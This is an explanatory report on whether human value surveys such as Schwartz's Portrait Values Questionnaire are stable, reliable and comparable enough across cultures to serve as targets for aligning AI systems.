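# Do survey measures of human values predict behavior well enough to serve as targets for AI alignment?

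## What value surveys measure and why they are proposed as AI targets

Psychologists and sociologists use value surveys to find out which broad goals people treat as guiding principles in their lives, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others. The most widely used surveys rest on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Researchers have used value surveys mainly to compare people and countries, and to explain votes, opinions and conduct. Since about 2023, some AI researchers have also used the survey scores of a person or a population as an alignment target, the standard that an AI system's behavior should meet.

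In practice, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly collect people's choices between alternative answers and train the model toward whatever those choices favor. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most of them never define values and use preferences in their place. For anyone who thinks preferences are a poor substitute, a values questionnaire is an obvious alternative, since it takes under ten minutes and has been tested for decades. But people fill it in about themselves, in general terms, with nothing at stake. If their answers predict their behavior poorly, a system built on those answers may serve people's descriptions of themselves rather than the people.

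### Values, attitudes, traits and preferences

Suppose an accountant who works for a city government turns down a better-paid job at a start-up. Her preference is her ranking of one job above the other. She may also have an attitude, which is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as thinking that start-ups are bad employers. She may have a trait, which is a habitual way of feeling or acting, such as worrying easily at work and everywhere else. If a value influenced her choice, it is security, a goal she thinks worth pursuing and one that would also matter when she picks a neighborhood, a pension or a political party. A person can have the trait without the value, since someone may worry a great deal without regarding safety as much of an ideal.

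Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists the features of values that most theorists agree on. Values are beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Each person also orders them by importance, and this order guides action because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, in Schwartz's example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while sacrificing some hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. How much a value contributes to an act depends on how relevant it is to the act and how important it is to the person.

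The accountant might equally have stayed out of loyalty to her colleagues, which Schwartz would class as benevolence, and her preference would look the same from outside. Attitudes are ambiguous in the same way, which is why Schwartz argues against inferring values from opinion questions. He cites a test of a popular four-item scale that asks people to choose among goals for their country and sorts them into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists". When researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. People's answers therefore reflected the state of the economy as well as any lasting priorities.

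A value is therefore a construct, a psychological quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers estimate from answers to several questions.

### Schwartz's ten values

Attempts to measure values go back at least to 1931, when Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport built a questionnaire around six value orientations. In the 1970s Milton Rokeach had people rank 36 values. He believed that people all hold the same values and differ only in how they rank them. Schwartz kept this idea and, as *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) explains, added that values also relate to one another in the same way for everyone.

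He derived the ten values from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating people with one another, and ensuring the group's survival. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row borders on the first. Each value is accompanied by a paraphrase of one of its portraits from a questionnaire described below.

| Value | Goal | A person who holds it, in the questionnaire |
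|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | wants to be rich |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | wants others to admire what they do |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | seeks out chances to have fun |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | looks for adventure and takes risks |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | makes their own decisions |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | wants everyone to have equal opportunities |
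| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | helps those around them |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | follows what family or faith handed down |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | obeys rules even when nobody is watching |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | avoids anything dangerous |

The circle places compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Power and achievement are neighbors because one act can often bring both. Power sits opposite concern for others' welfare because an act that secures dominance over people rarely protects them too. Broadly, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism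 shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue competing values, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings.

The borders between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience, because Schwartz always regarded the circle as a continuum that researchers could divide into more or fewer values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen, using data from 6,059 people in ten countries. It splits several of the original values, for example self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance and resources, and security into personal and societal. It also adds two values that lie on borders, face (protecting one's public image) and humility. The finer division can show differences that a single "security" score would hide.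 In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany cited in the paper, people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect harm from immigration, while concern for personal safety did not predict that view.

Two other instruments are common in this field. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores people on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory behind it specifies no relations among the five, as *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) notes in choosing Schwartz's model instead, so it has no counterpart to Schwartz's circle. The World Values Survey has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981 on religion, politics, work and family. It covers much more than values in Schwartz's sense, but it has included a ten-item version of his questionnaire, according to *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals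 With Schwartz's Human Values*. Schwartz's theory is the common choice in cross-cultural research. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 34 articles that used it and ten that used moral foundations.

### From answers to priorities

Most of the evidence comes from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Respondents read or hear short descriptions of people and report, on a six-point scale, how much each person is like them, instead of rating abstract words such as "equality". The assumption is that people can recognize their own values in someone else even if they have never put them into words. The 21-item version, PVQ-21, has been part of the European Social Survey, a large survey repeated every two years, since 2002. The newer PVQ-RR has 57 items and covers the nineteen values.

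The German research institute GESIS describes a two-step scoring procedure for the PVQ-21. Researchers first reverse the scale if necessary, so that 6 means "very much like me", and average the items for each value. Universalism has three items and the other values have two. Researchers then subtract the person's mean answer across all 21 items from each of these averages. The resulting centered score shows how much priority the person gives a value, with a score above zero meaning that it matters more to them than their values do on average and a score below zero meaning that it matters less.

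Two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, each answer the security items with a 5 and a 4. Ana's mean over the whole questionnaire is 4.0, while Ben's is 5.0 because he uses the top of the scale more freely.

| Value | Ana's answers | Raw | Centered | Ben's answers | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 5, 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
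| Power | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5, 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

Ana and Ben give security the same raw score, but that score is above Ana's average and below Ben's. Researchers subtract each person's average because some people rate nearly everything highly and would otherwise appear to hold strong values. The theory also holds that trade-offs between values drive behavior, so researchers want to measure each value's relative importance.

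Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the discarded average may reflect more than a habit of answering high or low, because someone who rates every value low may really be less guided by values than someone who rates several of them high. They add that this difference could matter for outcomes such as a sense of meaning in life. In five samples, the component that centering almost exactly removes accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variation in answers. This loss matters for a profile meant to show an AI system what a person cares about, because centered scores cannot distinguish someone with strong convictions from someone with weak ones who ranks the values the same way.

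A correlation, written r, shows how closely two measures, such as a value score and a behavior, are related. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of variance explained, or how much of the variation between people on one measure goes along with their variation on the other. A correlation of .30 therefore explains 9 percent of the variance. Correlations can also test whether values fit the proposed circle. If a behavior or belief has its highest correlation with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Religiosity usually fits this pattern, with its highest correlation for tradition and its lowest for hedonism.

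Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as answers to the items meant for one value become more similar. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports an average alpha of .57 for the PVQ-21, which is low, and .77 for the PVQ-RR when it is scored for the same ten values. Noise in the questionnaire accounts for some of the apparent weakness of values as predictors, because the correlation a study observes equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A true correlation of .40 between a value and a perfectly measured behavior would appear as about .30 with the PVQ-21 and about .35 with the PVQ-RR.

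That does not help a developer who has to use one person's scores, including their noise. A profile can also be much more reliable on some values than on others. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports alphas for the PVQ-RR from .59 for humility to .87 for the part of universalism that concerns nature. Neighboring values can be hard to separate as well. In the German sample of the 2012 European Social Survey, the estimated correlation between power and achievement was .98.

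### Two uses of a value profile

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. A construct-level target states priorities among named values and can be as simple as a list of numbers. For example, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses targets that score each of Schwartz's values between −1 and 1. Such targets have two uses, which need different evidence.

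One proposed use of value surveys is to describe the people whom an AI system serves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) make the fullest recent case for this use in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They took PVQ profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans and built a system that adapts its advice to them. For each request, a language model first labels each of the nineteen values as irrelevant to the question (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies each label by the user's centered score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. It then instructs the model to prioritize those two and lists the relevant values that the user rates below their own average.

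For example, Ana and Ben, scored on ten values instead of nineteen, both ask whether to leave a safe job for a better-paid one that involves managing staff. Their question might be labeled 1 for security, 1 for power and, because they would leave colleagues behind, 0.5 for benevolence. Multiplying these labels by Ana's scores gives +0.5 for security, −1.5 for power and +0.75 for benevolence, so her advice stresses benevolence and security and plays down power. Ben's products are −0.5, +0.5 and +0.25, so his advice stresses power and benevolence and plays down security, even though he and Ana gave the same answers to both security questions.

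In the strongest version of the system, which also involved training the model, the rank correlation between a user's priorities and the values an AI rater found in the advice rose from .13 to .52. This is evidence that developers can steer a model toward a profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not set out to test whether the profile describes the person accurately, and they write that predicting what users would choose is not their goal.

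The other use is to set the character of the AI system itself. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, proposed treating Schwartz's ten values as the axes of a space. GPT-4, with human correction, marks whether a model's answer supports a value (+1), opposes it (−1) or has no bearing on it (0), which gives the answer a position in the space. Developers choose a target position and train the model to move closer to it. Yao and colleagues hoped this would be clearer than the usual formula of "helpful, honest and harmless" and would cover risks nobody had yet listed. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, use the survey more directly, training models on survey questions paired with the ratings they want. They push one value down to the lowest point of the scale and hold the others where the model had them.

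A target for the system's character need not copy anyone's profile. *Model vs. User* (2026) argues that a model may properly share a user's orientation or voice a contrasting one, depending on the person and the context. A profile of a user such as Ana is wrong if it misdescribes her. Developers choose a chatbot's profile, so it cannot be inaccurate in that sense, but it can be a bad choice, or the trained model can fail to act on it. Evidence about how well surveys predict human behavior bears directly on profiles of users. It bears on a chatbot's profile mainly where developers justify that profile by pointing to what some population values.

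### The case against inferring everything from choices

Construct-level targets would replace, or at least supplement, reward inference, which estimates what someone wants from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. In its most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a neural network that maps text to a number approximating human preferences. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score high. Nobody has to name a value. The accountant's decision would enter as one comparison, staying over leaving, and a statistical model of how choices follow from wants would be used to assign a higher reward to whatever features distinguish staying from leaving.

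Critics think this loses important information about people's values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that treating choices as preferences mixes values with every other influence on a choice, so that an addict's choice counts as an authentic preference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that signals from interactions are fragmentary and tied to the situations they came from.

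None of this leads straight to Schwartz. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with the norms of the social role they fill, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Klingefjord and colleagues want values too, but they collect them by interviewing people about particular cases, because they find one-word values such as "freedom" too thin to judge an answer by. To get from the faults of preferences to survey scores, an advocate needs further claims, and the introduction to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's paper contains versions of all of them:

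1. People's value priorities are stable, so that a profile taken today still fits next year.
2. Scores are comparable across cultures, so that the same number means the same thing in Lagos and in Lyon.
3. Value priorities predict behavior.
4. They are informative about new situations, including ones in which nobody has yet seen the person choose.
5. On these counts they do better than reward inference.

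Full comparability matters most for comparing scores between groups, so a developer who serves users in one country could do without it. The claim about new situations is the proposal's main appeal, because an assistant constantly meets questions that its training data did not contain. The objection of Klingefjord and colleagues applies to this claim, since a value like "security" that is broad enough to cover jobs, pensions and elections may give little guidance on any one of them.

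Developers can also estimate value scores from choices, as reward inference does. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* used about 16,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to estimate a target for Schwartz's values, and the result was close to one that earlier researchers had set by hand. Survey-based targets and reward inference therefore differ partly in whether the evidence is self-report or observed choice, and only partly in whether the target names values.

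Value profiles must be stable to predict later behavior. If a person's profile changed from month to month, it could not forecast their conduct a year later, even if it fit them well on the day of the survey.

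## How stable a person's values are

Psychologists mean several things when they call values stable, and a value can be stable in one sense while it changes in another. Rank-order stability means that people keep their positions relative to one another, so that those who care more than others about security still do years later. Researchers report it as a retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Mean-level stability means that a group's average score stays the same, and profile stability means that the order of values within one person does. *Stick to your role!*, a paper on language models, gives an example: rank-order stability means that Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and profile stability means that Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Structural stability means that neighboring values on the value circle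 continue to go together and opposite ones continue to conflict.

The table gives invented centered scores for Ana, Ben and a third respondent, Carla, on two occasions four years apart.

| | Security, first survey | Security, second survey | Power, first survey | Power, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Carla | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
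| Average | −0.33 | +0.17 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Everyone's security score rises by half a point, so the retest correlation is a perfect 1 even though all three old scores are out of date. The average power score does not change, but Ben falls from first place to last and the retest correlation is −.5. Ana still puts security above power and Carla still puts power above security, but Ben has switched from power first to security first. Three people are too few to show anything about the circle.

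Poole and Jahanbakhsh's advice system picks two values from one user's centered scores, so it depends mostly on profile stability, but most studies report retest correlations instead.

### Retest correlations over months and years

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a systematic review of 25 adult samples, found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, reached a similar conclusion after following 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. The one exception was that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined.

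Estimates of how stable values are vary a good deal, partly because studies measure values differently. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) used the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) converted answers to Rokeach's older list into nine of Schwartz's values, which left only one item each for stimulation and power. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) showed people sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) reports four studies, three using ratings and one using a task similar to the one in Lake, Bardi and colleagues.

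| Study | People | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues, school study | 811 pupils, average age 15 | 9 months | .58 to .68 |
| Bardi and colleagues, adult study | 135 Australians aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | .26 to .58 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australians aged 18 to 75 | 2 years | .55 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start | 4 years, then 4 more | .69, then .77 on average |
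| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 1 to 3 years | .53 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | the same people | 12 years | .44 on average |

Retest correlations fall below 1 both because values change and because questionnaires are noisy. Leijen and colleagues had data from seven surveys of the same Dutch people, which helps separate the two causes. The correlation between one survey and the next was .53. If the drop from 1 were all lasting change, and each interval brought as much again, the correlation between the first and last surveys would be .53 to the sixth power, or about .02. It was actually .44, so most of the difference between two surveys must be noise or temporary fluctuation. If all of it is, the stability of the underlying values over twelve years is about .83 (.44 divided by .53). Correcting with Cronbach's alpha instead gives only about .65 for the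 seven values measured with more than one item, because alpha does not treat temporary fluctuation as noise.

Bardi and colleagues cite retest correlations of around .90 over a month and .60 over two years in samples without major life changes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that little of the noise is day-to-day variation and that most of the drop happens within the first year or two, although people may remember their answers after a month. The Dutch correlations fall only slightly after that first year or two. A person's answers seem to vary around a usual level rather than move steadily away from it.

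Researchers usually compare the stability of values with that of personality traits. In the same Australian panel, over the same two years, Lake and colleagues found an average retest correlation of .75 for traits and .55 for values. They measured traits with ratings and values with choices, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap. Two other studies, compared with each other, show the reverse order. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found a stability of .68 for medical students' traits between their first and third years, and the values of the young adults whom Vecchione and colleagues followed were more stable than that over four years.

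Lake and colleagues also found that most values are more stable in people who hold them strongly. For power over resources, the correlation was .25 around the 20th percentile of importance and .92 around the 80th. The average correlation across twenty values was .77 at the 80th percentile, about the same as for traits. Benevolence and security were exceptions, with correlations of only .50 to .58 at the 80th percentile. The general pattern would suit an AI system that works from a user's top values, but such a system would probably often rely on these two, which were the most important values in the sample overall.

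Self-reports could also be stable because people hold on to a fixed story about themselves. A three-year study, *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, therefore had other people describe the participants too. These observers' reports of the participants' values were no less stable than the self-reports or the observers' ratings of the participants' traits. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values*, by Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, found a median correlation of .47 between self-reports and observers' reports of values, close to the .51 for the Big Five personality traits. But observers can also hold on to a fixed view of a person, so their reports don't settle whether the values themselves are stable.

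### The order of values within one person

Leijen and colleagues correlated each Dutch panel member's ranking of nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was .70, which corresponds to a typical shift of two places per value. A quarter of the people had correlations below .47, and a few had nearly reversed their rankings. A shift of two places can change which two values an advice system would stress.

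Some of this stability comes from priorities that most people share. They rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even strangers' profiles tend to correlate. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports an overall stability of .66 over three years and a distinctive stability of .45, which leaves out what a profile shares with the average profile. The lower figure is the relevant one for personalized AI, because a developer could get the shared part from a population average without surveying the user.

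### Age and generation

Values change most in youth. Over the twelve years of the Dutch study, people born between 1980 and 1992 came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. The twelve-year retest correlation averaged .34 in the youngest generation and .47 among baby boomers.

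Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues argue in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that values keep developing for longer than most researchers assume. In two German panels, one of peace activists and one of the general population, they found that all values changed up to about age 40, as self-transcendence and conservation rose and self-enhancement fell. However, the general panel did not use a Schwartz questionnaire. Its two items for conservation were about having a happy partnership and having children, so some of the rise in conservation may only reflect people starting families.

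Comparing people of different ages at one time is a poor substitute for following them over time. Young Dutch people valued hedonism more than older ones did, but how much each generation valued it did not change over the twelve years. A single survey would have suggested that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

The same caution applies to a much larger study of 80,814 people, led by Andrés Gvirtz of King's College London and described in *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026). Four broad values explained roughly 4 percent of the variation in participants' ages, and twenty specific items explained around 12 percent. Older people put more weight on being attuned to others' needs but less on actively helping, although both belong to benevolence. Within conformity, they valued respect more and proper behavior less. Each person took the survey once, so these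 are differences between age groups, not changes within individuals as the article's title suggests. Many participants were also young Americans. But if individuals do change in the same way, their benevolence scores could stay the same while the specific things they value shift.

### Life events and the pattern of change

Major life events such as marriage, emigration or war might change values more than ageing does. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Sampling error could not explain nearly 98 percent of the variation between results, and they consider this variation too large to treat the average as a general effect. The largest changes were in conservation values, at .94 standard deviations after war or terrorism and .79 after regional economic upheaval, but these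 estimates come from only three and two samples, respectively.

Pop and David's method also makes the average hard to interpret. They counted the mere passing of time as an event, and its effects (.28 to .46) were about as large as those of education and larger than those of emigration. They did not predict the direction of change, and they report positive effects for all four groups of values, including those on opposite sides of the circle. If they ignored the sign of each change, random differences would push the average up.

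Other evidence points to smaller effects. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports negligible average changes between two surveys and retest correlations of .71 to .78 for the four broad groups of values. Bardi and colleagues scored the Australians in their adult study on how many life-changing events they had been through in two years. This score correlated at .25 with total value change and, together with age, explained about 8 percent of the variance in it. Tradition was the only specific value for which the score predicted the amount of change, and the score could not predict whether tradition would rise or fall. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to give up their faith. A developer who learned that a user had been bereaved would therefore have a reason to survey the user again, but would not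 know how to adjust the old profile.

When one of a person's values changes, others tend to change too. Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's first score on every value from the second, then tested whether these changes formed the same circle as the values. They roughly did in all four studies. A rise in one value tended to come with small rises in its neighbors and falls in its opposites. The proposed reason is that raising two opposing values leads to repeated conflict. For example, an employee who has come to care more about both obedience and independence will be torn whenever a superior asks for something objectionable, and will eventually come to care less about one of them.

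Centering forces a person's changes to add up to zero, so some values must fall when others rise. It does not require the opposing values to be the ones that fall, but Vecchione and colleagues also found that they tended to do so over eight years. The pattern is loose, since two dimensions captured only about a third of the variation in change, and among new university students, increases in hedonism went with decreases in stimulation, a neighboring value. A rise in a user's security score is therefore a reason to suspect that self-direction or stimulation has fallen, but it cannot replace a new survey.

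A person's value profile may help predict how stable it will be. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples and found that those whose values fitted the circle poorly at the start changed more afterward. They think inner conflict drives the change. Careless answers would produce much the same result, since they look incoherent and differ the next time.

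### How often to measure again

Most adults' value priorities are fairly stable, and the greater weakness of a value profile is that it comes from a single survey. In the Dutch panel, replacing a twelve-year-old score with one from the last few years would raise its correlation with a person's current answers from .44 to about .53. Averaging two recent surveys would raise it to about .61, if any two of the person's surveys correlate at .53. Surveying people twice would therefore improve a developer's profiles nearly as much as keeping them up to date. After that, a new survey every several years should be enough for people past 40. Teenagers and people in their twenties would need one every year or two, as would anyone who has just been through a major upheaval.

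Updating value profiles on a schedule does not settle which changes an AI system should follow. Finnish adolescents and students gave security more importance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later returned to their earlier level, according to a study that Bardi and colleagues cite. A system that updated its profiles that autumn would have kept emphasizing security after its users had stopped. Bardi and colleagues lean toward counting even temporary changes as real, which makes sense for describing people but less sense for a profile meant to last for years.

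An AI system may also change its users' values. In the studies that Pop and David pooled, deliberate attempts to shift self-transcendence or self-enhancement values moved them by about half a standard deviation. An assistant that keeps stressing benevolence might have a similar but smaller effect, and the next survey would then record the assistant's influence as the user's priorities.

If a target describes a whole population, changes in who makes up that population matter more than changes in individuals' values. The Dutch average for hedonism can rise as younger generations replace older ones, even if no one's values change, and a developer would have to decide whether to update the target. Most of the studies that tracked the same adults over time come from Europe, Australia and New Zealand, so they give little guidance on how often to survey users in places such as Lagos.

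## Whether value scores can be compared across cultures

Even if people's priorities are stable, they may be hard to compare between countries. If the average security score is 4.7 in one country and 4.2 in another, people in the first may care more about security, or they may find the questions easier to agree with. The difference could also arise because a translator chose a milder word or because a question touches on a sensitive subject in one country. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it works the same way in every group, which psychologists test with a statistical model of how people's values produce their answers.

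### The levels of invariance

The model has the same form for every item in the questionnaire:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how important something, such as security, is to the person. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose value is zero on the model's scale, so a higher intercept means people agree with the item more readily, whatever their values. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

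Researchers fit this model to several groups at once, then require more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | Whether the same values can be told apart |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How values relate to other things, such as age or behavior |
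| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Each restriction makes the model fit the data a little worse, and researchers reject a level if the fit worsens too much. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) uses a common rule that the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, should fall by no more than .01. Many researchers also accept partial invariance, in which at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts and the rest may differ.

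Suppose people in two countries, A and B, care equally about security, averaging 0.5 on the model's scale. The survey has two security items, one about living in secure surroundings and one about wanting a strong state that defends its citizens. Country B was recently a dictatorship, so its people are warier of a strong state than people in A who are equally concerned about security, and the intercept of the strong-state item is one point lower in B.

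| Item | Loading in both | Intercept in A | Average answer in A | Intercept in B | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure surroundings | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Strong state | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Security score | | | 4.7 | | 4.2 |

Country B scores half a point lower on security, although its people care about it just as much. Centering would remove a general habit of giving low answers, but it hardly helps when only one item is affected. Lowering one answer by one point reduces the mean of all 21 items by about 0.05, so centering only shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.45. Ana, the respondent from earlier, had a centered security score of +0.5. If she had grown up in country B with the same values, her score would be about +0.05, and an advice system might replace security with another value that matters less to her.

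Correlations within country B are safer. Everyone's answer drops by the same amount, so the people who care most about security still tend to score highest, and their scores are as closely related to behavior such as buying insurance as they would be without the drop. An unequal loading would weaken these correlations more. If the strong-state item had a loading of 0.1 in country B, answers to it would barely depend on people's concern for security, and the security score would predict behavior less well for that reason alone.

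### The PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, were the first to test a values questionnaire for invariance across so many groups. They combined PVQ-RR responses that researchers around the world had collected from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions.

They first checked whether the questionnaire measures each of the nineteen values reliably, and set the threshold at a Cronbach's alpha of .60 because each value has only three items. Fifteen values passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction in thought passed in 35, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. Results also varied by country, with 18 values passing in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom but only 12 in the Philippines. The four broad groups of values (self-transcendence,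 conservation, openness to change and self-enhancement) were reliable everywhere, so a developer who wants one target for many countries would have more reliable measures with those four but would lose much of the detail.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then tested invariance separately for each broad group of values. For self-transcendence, the fit index was .953 at the configural level, .947 at the metric level and .877 at the scalar level. Conservation followed the same pattern, and openness to change narrowly passed the metric test. The items for these values therefore seem to measure the same things with about the same strength in all 49 groups of respondents, but people agree with them more readily in some groups than in others.

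Fit was worse for self-enhancement. The model that separates achievement from two kinds of power met all the standards of fit in only 22 groups, and it fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. It passed at the configural level and nearly passed at the metric level only after Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed for extra correlation between answers to some closely worded items, such as the two about having ambitions and being successful. Fit tended to be worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest this is because people distinguish less finely between kinds of self-interest when resources are scarce.

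None of the four broad groups reached scalar invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore advise against comparing countries' average scores on a value, but they hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing what values correlate with and how countries rank them. Equal loadings justify comparing correlations, but comparing rankings is harder to defend, because a country's ranking depends on its average scores, and unequal intercepts change those averages.

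The PVQ-RR measures each value with three items, so if people answer one item a point lower, the value's average falls by a third of a point. For most of the nineteen values, that is roughly the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 49 groups' averages. A shift of that size would move achievement from tenth place to fifteenth when the values are ranked by their typical averages in the study. It could not reverse the order of benevolence and power, which are about two points apart. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore fairly secure, but the order in the middle could partly reflect wording and circumstances.

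Most of the samples were also convenience samples, and many were mostly students. Only two came from sub-Saharan Africa, one in Ghana and one in South Africa, and both used the English version. Nobody collected data in Nigeria, so whether a score means the same thing there as in France is still largely untested.

### The PVQ-21 in Europe

The European Social Survey draws nationally representative samples, but its shorter questionnaire separates values less well. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analyzed data from the 20 countries in its first round. They could distinguish only five to eight of the ten values, depending on the country. For the joint analysis they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. These seven reached metric invariance, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered the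 fit index from .91 to .82.

Value scores can be easier to compare across smaller sets of countries. Davidov and colleagues compared Denmark and Spain after letting the intercepts of five items differ. Spaniards gave more importance than Danes to security, by 0.91 of a point, and to power and achievement, by 0.42, while Danes gave more to hedonism, by 0.40. All seven values were also comparable between Denmark and Belgium, but only five were between Belgium and Spain. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of countries rather than rely on the questionnaire's general record.

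A longer questionnaire helps a few more values pass the test for comparability. Cieciuch and Davidov gave the 40-item version to students in Germany and Poland and found partial scalar invariance for nine of the ten values. When they repeated the analysis with only 21 of the items, they found it for seven. But partial invariance requires only two matching items per value, and these are easier to find among four or five items than among two. The extra items may therefore help a value pass without making the full set of items more comparable.

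### Whether the value circle holds everywhere

These tests mostly concern how items relate to values, not how values relate to one another. An AI system relies on the value circle if it treats a high score on one value as a sign of a low score on the opposite one. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled their 49 groups, the nineteen values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. When they analyzed the groups separately, all of them matched the pooled pattern on the first of its two dimensions, and 40 matched it on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second.

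Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, found much more variation. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values from 88 studies, which included the European Social Survey and had 251,239 respondents in total. They grouped tables with similar patterns into eight clusters and tested each cluster against a mathematical model of the circle. Three clusters, containing a little under half of the tables, fitted the model well statistically and also matched its order of values. These clusters consisted largely of samples from German-speaking, Latin European, Latin American, Nordic and English-speaking countries.

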